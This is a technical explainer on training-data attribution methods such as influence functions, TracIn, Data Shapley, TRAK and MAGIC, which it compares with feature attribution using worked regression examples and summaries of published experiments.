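H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the rate of change of a target m, such as a prediction or the loss on a test example, is ∇m·dθ/dε. Multiplying it by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z:

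(1/n) · ∇m · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

In the regression, the squared error on (1, 1) is (w − 1)², whose slope at w = 2 is 2. The Hessian is also 2, and the prediction 3w has a slope of 3. The estimate is therefore ½ · 3 · ½ · 2 = 1.5, but the true effect is 3.

The estimate is too small because the prediction changes faster as the removed point's weight falls. If the point (1, 1) has weight u and the other point has weight 1, the best slope is (3 + u)/(1 + u). Halving u from 1 to ½ raises the prediction from 6 to 7, and reducing it from ½ to 0 raises the prediction from 7 to 9. The influence function applies the initial rate to the entire removal. Equivalently, its Hessian still includes the curvature from the removed point. Without that point, the Hessian is 1 and the formula gives the actual change of 3.

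With n points at x = 1, the estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true effect, so with 1,000 points it is 0.1% too small. The error can still be large in a big dataset if one unusual example almost entirely determines a parameter.

Leaving the Hessian out of the influence formula can make harmful training examples look helpful. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training picture of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test picture of a 7, because pixel values are never negative. The full formula identified many of the 7s as harmful.

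A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang instead approximate the product ∇m·H⁻¹ once per prediction, using multiplications that each take about as long as computing a gradient, and then combine it with every training gradient. They tested this on a logistic regression with 55,000 training pictures by removing the 500 most influential ones, one at a time, and retraining. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. However, logistic regression has a *convex* (bowl-shaped) loss, unlike neural networks.

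### Following the training run

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, keep the dataset as it is and follow the loss on a test example z′ during training. Whenever gradient descent uses a training example z, the loss on z′ changes a little. Their method, *TracIn*, adds up a first-order estimate of these reductions:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ ηt · ∇L(z, θt) · ∇L(z′, θt),

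where the sum runs over the steps t that use z, and ηt is the step size. Apart from the approximation, the scores of all training examples add up to the total reduction in the loss on z′. The idea resembles integrated gradients, with the training run as the path. In practice, TracIn uses a few saved copies of the parameters instead of every step.

The total is stable, but the individual scores depend on how long training lasts. Suppose the regression starts at w = 0 and takes steps of size 0.25 on the average loss, and TracIn traces the prediction at x = 3. After one step, the two points' scores are +0.75 and +2.25. After ten steps they are −4.5 and +10.5, and after a hundred, −72 and +78. The slope has settled by then, but the scores keep growing because the two points' gradients still push the slope in opposite directions. A network that fits nearly all its training data has less of this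 problem, because its gradients shrink towards zero.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by giving 10% of the pictures in CIFAR-10 wrong labels and ranking every picture by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and another method. All three methods used only the network's last layer. This is good evidence that TracIn finds mislabelled pictures, but it doesn't test whether the scores predict the effect of removing pictures from the training set.

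### Learning from many training runs

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) presents Data Shapley, which treats training examples as players in a game. The value v(S) of a set of examples S is the performance of a model trained only on S, and each example's score is the same average of marginal contributions as in SHAP.

To apply this to the regression's prediction, assume the model's slope is 0 before training. Adding (1, 1) first raises the prediction from 0 to 3, while adding it second lowers the prediction from 9 to 6. The score for (1, 1) is the average of these two changes, which is 0, even though deleting the point changes the prediction by 3. The other point's score is 6.

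Ghorbani and Zou argue that a fair valuation must satisfy the dummy, symmetry and linearity axioms. Leave-one-out satisfies all three, although they say it doesn't. It fails completeness, an axiom that Shapley's theorem needs but their list omits. Their experiments are better evidence for preferring Data Shapley to leave-one-out. When they searched three datasets for wrong labels, Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections on all three, while leave-one-out did about as well as random inspection on two of them.

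They also scored data from 22 British health centres on its value for predicting colon cancer, and the Nottingham centre's score was noticeably negative. They suspect this is because age, the strongest predictor in the full data, didn't differ significantly between diagnosed and healthy people in Nottingham.

Every v(S) requires a training run, so Ghorbani and Zou sample random orders and stop each one when further examples hardly change the performance. *Datamodels* also need many runs. They do to the training set what LIME does to an input: train models on random subsets S1, …, Sm, then use the lasso to predict the output f(Sj) from which examples were in the subset. The scores are the coefficients β that minimise

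(1/m) · Σ ( β·1Sj − f(Sj) )² + λ · Σ |βi|,

where 1Sj is a list of ones and zeros marking the examples in Sj. *Datamodels* (2022) reports an almost perfect match between these predictions and the outputs of image classifiers trained on new subsets. The fit may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs, however.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, get similar results from a handful of models. TRAK approximates the network as linear in its parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. It shortens each gradient with a random projection to a manageable list of numbers φ, and scores training example i by

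φ(z) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φi · (1 − pi),

where z is the test example, Φ stacks the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and pi is the probability that the model gives to example i's correct label. Examples that the model already finds easy therefore score low. The matrix ΦᵀΦ plays the part of the Hessian. TRAK averages over several models trained on random subsets and finally sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues report that on an image task and a language task it can be as accurate as datamodels and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

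*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that treating the network as linear causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from the rest. It also finds that projecting the gradients to too few numbers may lose that separation. Its proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many modern networks.

The table gives each method's scores for the regression. A positive score means that including the point raises the prediction, so the signs are opposite to those of the leave-one-out effects above. The datamodel here is fit to all four subsets, with a constant term and no penalty.

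| Method | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Influence function | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| TracIn, ten steps | −4.5 | +10.5 | 6 |
| Data Shapley | 0 | +6 | 6 |
| Datamodel | 0 | +6 | 6 |

### Testing the scores

The usual test is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues define as follows.

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, such as 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
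2. Train models on each subset and record their average output for a test example. Park and colleagues trained five per subset.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many test examples.

A perfect method scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Because only the order counts, a method can score well even if its estimates are the wrong size. In the regression, each half-size subset is a single point, and the two subsets give predictions of 3 and 9. The influence function puts them in the right order and scores 1, although its estimates are half the true effects.

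Step 3 assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its members' influences, which can be badly wrong. Adding a second copy of (1, 3) to the regression changes the prediction to 7. Deleting one copy lowers the prediction by 1, so the two leave-one-out effects sum to a drop of 2, but deleting both copies lowers it by 4. Pruthi and colleagues consider near-copies a reason to prefer TracIn, which scores each copy by the training steps that used it. The LDS is a weak check on this problem, since a random half of the data seldom leaves out a whole cluster of similar examples. Someone who wants to know the effect of removing one newspaper's articles should test that removal directly.

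### What influence functions approximate in a neural network

By 2022, several studies had found that influence functions predict retraining poorly in neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources and measured each on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. Three of them accounted for most of it:

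- A network has many minima, and retraining from scratch can end in a different one. The influence function describes only small moves from the current parameters.
- The Hessian of a network often has no usable inverse, so software adds a constant λ to its diagonal. This *damping* has the same effect as penalising the parameters for moving far.
- Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Much of the change after retraining then comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the deleted example.

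The other two were the straight-line approximation that halved the estimate in the regression and the inexact inversion of the Hessian. These were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately answer another question. They call the answer the *proximal Bregman response function*. It starts from the trained parameters θs and finds the θ that minimises

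(1/n) · Σ D( fθ(xi), fθs(xi) ) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θs‖².

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values. D is a distance measure that depends on the loss. For squared error, it is the squared difference. Together, the terms describe how the model would change if it forgot z but otherwise behaved as much as possible as before.

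In the regression, with λ = 0, forgetting gives a slope of 3, the same as retraining. In a network, the two results can differ greatly. Forgetting probably works as well as retraining for finding mislabelled examples, but it is a poor substitute when a writer asks what the model would have been like if the company had never used her books.

### Randomness between training runs

Retraining gives a different model each time because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. The effect of one example can easily be smaller than the differences between runs.

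*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) includes this randomness in the definition of influence by comparing the distribution of outputs over training runs with and without an example. The comparison can use the mean, the variance or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression task, removing one training point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that comparing only the averages would have missed.

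They also prove, under certain assumptions that do not include convexity, that influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through a long training run. This helps explain why the formula is useful for networks. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) extends the distributional approach to large language models.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead fixes the initial parameters and the data order, so that the training data alone determine the model. There is then an exact answer to how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

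MAGIC gives every training example a weight and computes the exact derivative of the trained model's output with respect to all the weights. It works backwards through the training run, adding up each step's contribution to that derivative. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it scored 0.97, while TRAK and an influence function did no better than chance.

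Part of that gap arises because TRAK averages over models to predict a typical run rather than one particular run. But MAGIC's predictions were also the right size, while the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

MAGIC computes an exact derivative, but even an exact derivative can mispredict the effect of a large change. On the two-point regression, MAGIC would predict 1.5, just like the influence function of Koh and Liang. It does well in these tests because 1% of a large dataset is a small change, and its accuracy falls when the removed share grows to 20%. It also requires *smooth* training, in which small changes in the weights have orderly effects, and ordinary training procedures often need adjusting first.

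The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Explaining one prediction takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model, so explaining 1,000 would take the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. TRAK takes longer to explain a single prediction, but it can explain a thousand in little more time than one. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the derivatives for many predictions at once.

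### Language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by Roger Grosse and colleagues, was the first major application of influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. The team replaced the Hessian with a damped approximation that has no negative curvature, and adopted Bae and colleagues' account of what the scores mean. The influence function that failed on Gemma-2B used the same kind of approximation. That failure doesn't refute the 2023 scores, which were never exact predictions of retraining, but it does mean that a list of top-scoring documents is weak evidence about how the model would behave if trained without them.

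Later work gives other reasons to be cautious about influence scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not verify that the top-scoring examples have the property being studied. An example could score highly because it shares some other feature with the prompt. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies of language models found that influence scores can correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting data.

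In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model towards and away from a text it generated, and measure how the loss on each training example changes. They report better results than earlier methods on influence metrics.

Another difficulty is that a single test answer may not represent the behaviour that a developer cares about. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of a concept's activation. The concept is a direction v in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil", and the score has the familiar form

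∇(v · a(xtest)) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z),

where a(xtest) is the model's activation on a test prompt. For a prompt about revenge that also led the model to mention legal matters, ordinary influence functions picked out training data on legal terms and tax relief. Concept Influence picked out data on criminality and conspiracy theories.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by fine-tuning 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on four datasets, then retraining them without the highest-scoring examples. Half of each dataset was harmless and half was harmful (bad medical advice, for example). Training on such harmful data can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics too. The retrained models were substantially less "evil", as rated by another language model. Concept Influence did better than influence functions on all four datasets, but it isn't faster. The table gives the time to score 1,000 examples,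 excluding the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. The two quick methods are approximations that drop the Hessian and compare activations with v.

| Method | What it compares with v | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Nothing: it uses the test loss | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Training gradients | 1,170 |
| Projection Difference | The training answer's activation minus that of the model's own answer | 142 |
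| Vector Filter | The training answer's activation | 57 |

Vector Filter, the quickest method, did best on a real dataset of conversations. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. With only the 5% of the data that Vector Filter rated safest, the model still reached 67, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Vector Filter checks whether an example looks like the trait and doesn't estimate the effect of training on it. This works when the harmful data resemble the harmful behaviour. On mathematics problems with wrong solutions, where the connection is less direct, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely and the gradient-based methods did better.

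Scores from influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the influence of particular data. The parties to a dispute over payment for training data would therefore need to agree on the method before anyone computes the scores.

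## Why do feature attribution and training-example influence answer different questions?

Training set A contains the points (1, 1) and (1, 3). The example regression, y = w·x, fitted to these points has a slope of 2 and predicts 6 at x = 3. Training set B contains the point (1, 2) twice and gives the same slope.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | (1, 1) and (1, 3) | (1, 2) and (1, 2) |
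| Trained model | f(x) = 2x | f(x) = 2x |
| Feature attribution at x = 3, baseline 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out effects at x = 3 | +3 and −3 | 0 and 0 |

Deleting one example from set B changes nothing, because the remaining copy still gives a slope of 2.

A feature attribution method must return the same score for both training sets because the model, input and baseline are the same. This holds even if the method violates implementation invariance, the axiom that networks with identical outputs get identical scores, because the two models also have the same parameter. Methods that use a network's inner layers, such as Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT, would therefore also fail to distinguish the two training sets. Even a perfectly faithful feature score can't be used to identify which training examples mattered.

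Conversely, two models can have the same influence scores but different feature attributions. Suppose set A has a second column that is an exact copy of the first, and the new input is (3, 3). One model uses only the first column, and another uses only the second. Both have a slope of 2 and predict 6, and the leave-one-out effects are +3 and −3 for both. But with a baseline of (0, 0), the feature attributions are (6, 0) for the first model and (0, 6) for the second.

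Studying the influential examples wouldn't show which of the two columns the model relies on, because the columns agree in all of them. The wolf and husky classifier, whose training pictures showed wolves only in snow, has the same problem. The wolf pictures could be influential whether it had learned to recognise the animal or the snow.

| | Feature attribution | Training-example influence |
|---|---|---|
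| What varies | Parts of one input | The training data |
| What stays fixed | The trained model | The input and the training procedure |
| Counterfactual | What would this model output for a different input? | What would a model trained on different data output for this input? |
| Access needed | The model, and for some methods its gradients | The training data, plus gradients, saved parameters or the means to retrain |
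| Cost | One backward pass to tens of thousands of model runs | Usually a gradient for every training example, and up to hundreds of thousands of training runs |
| Typical use | Finding which part of an input moved a prediction | Finding wrong labels and the sources of a behaviour |

An outsider who can only query a company's model can compute LIME or SHAP scores, but computing training-example influence scores requires the training data.

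### Borderline cases

Some feature scores do involve retraining. Lundberg and Lee describe *Shapley regression values*, an older method for linear models with correlated features. It sets v(S) to the prediction of a model trained on only the features in S, so it requires training a separate model for every subset of features. Unlike influence methods, which delete training examples, this method deletes features from the training data.

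The resulting scores can differ between two training sets that produce the same model. Set C has inputs (1, 1) and (2, 1) with labels 2 and 4, and set D has inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with labels 2 and 0. Least squares without a constant term gives f = 2·x1 for both.

| Columns used in training | Prediction at (1, 1), set C | Prediction at (1, 1), set D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 2 | 2 |
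| x2 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| **Shapley regression values** | **(0.5, 1.5)** | **(2, 0)** |

The full model ignores x2 in both cases, but in set C x2 gets most of the credit because a model trained without x1 can use x2 instead. Shapley regression values therefore describe how the prediction would differ if the developer had never collected a column. They don't identify which training rows mattered, and they can mislead someone who wants to know which columns the existing model uses.

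SHAP needs no retraining, but it is another borderline case when its baselines come from the training data, because those data then directly affect the feature scores. In this example, the score is the slope times the distance of x from its average in the training data. Sets A and B both have a slope of 2 and an average x of 1, so the score for x = 3 is 2 · (3 − 1) = 4 with either set. The points (2, 4) and (4, 8) also give a slope of 2, but their average x is 3, so the score for x = 3 is 0.

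The calculation uses the data only as a baseline for comparison and doesn't use their labels. The analyst could switch to other baselines without retraining. The scores also don't track influence. The leave-one-out effects are zero for both this last set and set B, but their SHAP values are 0 and 4.

### The same techniques

The two kinds of method look much more alike in their mathematics. Zhang and colleagues sort them by technique and find training-example influence counterparts for most of the familiar feature attribution methods.

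| Technique | For features | For training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | Occlusion | Leave-one-out |
| Average over all orders of joining | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Fit a linear model to random removals | LIME | Datamodels |
| Use first derivatives | Gradient × input | Similarity of loss gradients |
| Use second derivatives | Integrated Hessians, which score interactions | Influence functions |
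| Add up changes along a path | Integrated gradients | TracIn |

One framework groups feature attribution and training-example influence with a third family, which scores a model's internal components, as activation patching does. In this framework, all three families use a function to score the factors behind one output, but they differ in which factors they score.

They argue for a single framework partly because gaps in such a table suggest new methods. For example, several rules from game theory have so far been used only for features, and second derivatives are common for features and training examples but not for components. Solutions can also transfer between families, as when SmoothGrad steadies its scores by averaging over noisy inputs and TRAK steadies its scores by averaging over several trained models.

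Zhang and colleagues also argue that a developer may need all three kinds of score for one problem. If a model is biased, feature scores may reveal a discriminatory pattern in the inputs, influence scores may identify the training examples behind it, and component scores may locate the part of the network to edit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view that the fields do better apart because each has its own alternatives to compare against, such as models that are interpretable by design for feature attribution and other ways of selecting training data for influence methods. They see this as compatible with a shared framework.

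There is a good case that feature attribution and training-example influence share techniques, and they share weaknesses too. Occlusion gives both "awful" and "terrible" a score of zero when either word alone is enough for a negative classification, and leave-one-out gives both copies in set B a score of zero for the same reason.

But scores computed with the same technique can mean different things. Feature attribution and influence functions can both take derivatives of the same formula, but with respect to different quantities. In the regression, the prediction is w·x, with w = 2 and x = 3. Feature attribution uses the slope with respect to x, which is w, or 2. An influence function uses the slope with respect to w, which is x, or 3, and combines it with an estimate of how much each training example changes w.

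The same is true of Shapley values. SHAP with a baseline of 0 gives the feature x all 6 units of the prediction. If an untrained model predicts 0, Data Shapley splits the same 6 units between the training examples as 0 and 6 for set A, and as 3 and 3 for set B. Completeness holds in each case, but a feature's share doesn't determine an example's share.

### Which bugs does each kind of method find?

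In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted different bugs in image classifiers and checked whether attribution maps exposed them. For the two bugs in the training data, they used 8,600 training pictures of birds and dogs. In an appendix, they tried influence functions on three of the bugs but gave figures for only two.

| Bug | Feature attribution | Influence functions |
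|---|---|---|
| All birds on a sky background, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Maps resembled maps of the background alone (similarity 0.78 to 0.98) | 91% of the top-ranked training pictures had the planted backgrounds |
| 10% of training labels wrong | Maps hardly changed between right and wrong labels (similarity 0.73 to 0.99) | Finding a mislabelled picture meant checking 11% of the training set on average |
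| Upper layers accidentally reset | Guided backpropagation and some related methods didn't react | Not tested |
| Pictures unlike the training data | Maps often looked normal | No result reported |

Mislabelled training pictures show the difference between the two kinds of method most clearly. For each mislabelled picture, Adebayo and colleagues compared the map from a model trained with the wrong label to the map from a model trained with the right one. The two maps were similar for every method they tested. We would expect this if both models respond to the dog's head and ears, whichever label they learned. The label isn't part of the picture, so a map of pixel scores can't include a score for it.

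For influence functions, researchers ranked training pictures by *self-influence*, the effect of a picture on its own loss. If 10% of the labels were wrong, as in the main test, a perfect ranking would place the mislabeled pictures an average of 5% of the way down the list, and a random ranking would place them 50% of the way down. An average of 11% is therefore good, though it comes from only 50 pictures.

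The background results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with the same method's map of the empty background, and they calibrated the similarity measure with random noise but not with a normal model. VarGrad scored 0.98 in this comparison but only 0.075 against a plain mask of the background. In their later study of hospital tags, maps often highlighted the tag even when the model didn't rely on it. The 91% for influence functions is also hard to interpret, because they don't say what share of all the training pictures had planted backgrounds. They call for much more testing of influence functions.

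They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated each model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5. They rejected a model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. A model that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2 with gradient and SmoothGrad maps and 3 with integrated gradients, and some testers still recommended it.

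### Do the scores agree on text?

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) compared gradient × input with influence functions on sentiment analysis, where the model labels a text as positive or negative, and natural language inference, where it predicts whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a version of the language model BERT on 10,000 examples for each task.

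Before comparing the methods, the researchers checked the influence scores by removing training examples and retraining the model. When they removed the 10% of examples that most supported a prediction, the model's confidence in it fell by 6.0 percentage points on the sentiment task and 11.6 on the inference task. Removing a random 10% changed it by −1.7 and +0.1 points. The scores therefore identified groups of examples that mattered, which is easier than predicting the effect of a single example. Scoring all 10,000 examples for one prediction took about ten minutes on a graphics card, even with most of the network frozen to save time.

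They then deleted one word from each test input, recomputed the influence scores and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed in the top ten. They reasoned that if the two kinds of score are consistent, deleting the word that most supports the prediction should change the top ten the most.

| Deleted word | Sentiment: examples that stayed | Inference: examples that stayed |
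|---|---|---|
| Most positive score | 65% | 46% |
| Middle score | 84% | 79% |
| Most negative score | 76% | 33% |

This held for sentiment but not for inference, where deleting the most negative word changed the list more. The comparison used only 50 test inputs for sentiment and 30 for inference. The mismatch doesn't show that either method is wrong, since a word can matter to a prediction without appearing in the training examples that shaped it.

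One of the inference examples suggests a reason. The model correctly judged that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The most influential training examples were about unrelated subjects, but in each of them the two sentences shared many words. The model may have learned to answer "follows" when the sentences share many words, rather than how active and passive sentences correspond. Scores for single words can't show this pattern, because it is a relation between the two sentences.

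The researchers checked whether the training examples with extreme influence scores, positive or negative, also had unusually high word overlap. This pattern was about five times as strong for test sentences built to overlap completely as for ordinary ones. They caution that the pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model exploited the overlap.

### Scoring parts of training examples

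A list of influential training examples leaves the reader to guess what they have in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) automates that step with *training-feature attribution*, which attributes the influence score to the words of the training example. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to those words.

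They tested this on film reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as 8/10. A classifier meant to judge the prose can rely on the number instead, and giving reviews the most misleading rating flipped 38% of its predictions. They then measured how often a method's top five words included a number from 1 to 10. Integrated gradients, applied to the test review, included one for 78% of reviews. Influence scores alone never did, because they can't rank the words within a training review. Methods combining influence scores with feature attribution ranged from 48% to 99%, so some did worse than integrated gradients alone.

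The combined approach has a clearer advantage when the clue is a relation between words. In the complete-overlap inference test, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting words in the test input can't single out the overlap. Training examples also contain words that don't overlap, so highlighting words there can. The combined methods gave the top score to a word that appeared in both sentences of the training example in 38% to 81% of cases, compared with 17% for a random choice.

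Pezeshkpour and colleagues also used influential examples to find a previously unknown fault in a model that answers yes/no questions. For questions of the form "Is X the same as Y?", the most influential training examples often had the same wording. When the researchers changed "the same as" to "different from", every answer should have flipped, but only 23% did. This check is more convincing than the influence scores because it measures the model's answers directly.

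In a small study, nine graduate students looked for words that the researchers had planted in the training data to give away the label. The students found 3.7% of the words with influence scores alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients alone and 47.0% with both. Most gave up early when they had only influence scores. The students also queried the model about 29 times with both methods, compared with 22 for integrated gradients alone, which may partly explain why they found more words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat is that the approach needs test inputs on which the planted or accidental clue makes a difference. Someone has to collect those inputs before knowing what the clue is.

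### From words to regions of training images

Koh and Liang had already calculated how changing a training image would alter a prediction, but they used this to design attacks with changes too small to see. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* uses the same kind of calculation to explain predictions. It scores a training image by the cosine similarity between its loss gradient and the test image's. The similarity is high if a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other. The gradient of this similarity with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heat map of that image.

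The map depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, it highlights the person for a test image of a person and the dog for a test image of a dog.

The paper illustrates the idea with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of strength λ on large coefficients. The true rule is y = x1 + x2, but x2 is zero in every training example except one, (0, c), whose label is c. Minimising ½(w2·c − c)² + ½λ·w2² gives

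w2 = c² / (c² + λ).

With c = 2 and λ = 1, w2 is 0.8, so the model predicts 4 for the input (0, 5). The three kinds of score divide these 4 units as follows:

| Kind of score | What receives the 4 units |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution, baseline (0, 0) | x2 in the input |
| Training-example influence | The example (0, 2) |
| Training feature attribution | x2 in the example (0, 2) |

The result is correct, but the example is an easy test because the other feature of (0, 2) is zero and so couldn't have received any credit under the paper's formula.

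A more realistic test used CIFAR-10. For each of 50 test images, the researchers took the 20 most helpful images from a pool that the network hadn't trained on. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The table shows the change in loss on the test image, where a negative number is an improvement.

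| Pixels kept | Highest-scoring pixels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

The highest-scoring pixels helped significantly more than random ones up to 60%, but no masked image helped as much as the complete one. The paper describes the test as retraining, although it is a single extra step on a finished network. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of that kind of step, so the test gives little evidence of how the network would have turned out if it had been trained on masked images from the start.

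### One misclassified sheep

The same paper traces a mistake to its cause. The researchers added a red square to the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The test pictures had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows.

For one of these sheep, they tried both kinds of method:

| Method | What it highlighted | What the developer can do next |
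|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the test picture | Mainly the sheep | Alter the animal or its surroundings and see whether the prediction changes |
| Influence of training pictures | Sheep with red squares | Inspect these pictures for wrong labels or a shared oddity |
| Training feature attribution | The red squares | Remove the squares from the training pictures and retrain |

Grad-CAM can't find the cause here because it depends on the patterns present in the test picture, and the square isn't there. According to the paper, the same is true of all methods that analyse only the test picture, but that claim is too strong. Suppose the sheep logit includes the term 5·s, where s is 1 if the square is present and 0 if it isn't. The gradient for s is 5 even when the square is missing. Integrated gradients with a baseline that contains the square would give s a score of (0 − 1) × 5 = −5, though only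 someone who already suspected the square would choose that baseline.

Before retraining, the developer can confirm the shortcut by adding a red square to pictures of cows and checking whether the network now calls them sheep. The researchers ran a similar check on CIFAR-10. As they put a coloured patch on a larger share of the dog pictures in training, the network more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and the maps of the training pictures concentrated more on the patch.

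Deleting the influential pictures isn't always the right repair. In another of the paper's cases, a network classified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training pictures were a dalmatian that looked like the sheep and a photograph of a dog and a sheep together, in which the map highlighted the dog. The dalmatian is correctly labelled, and deleting it could make the network worse at recognising dogs. Adding photographs of similar-looking sheep would be safer, and the developer could crop the photograph of both animals or give it both labels.
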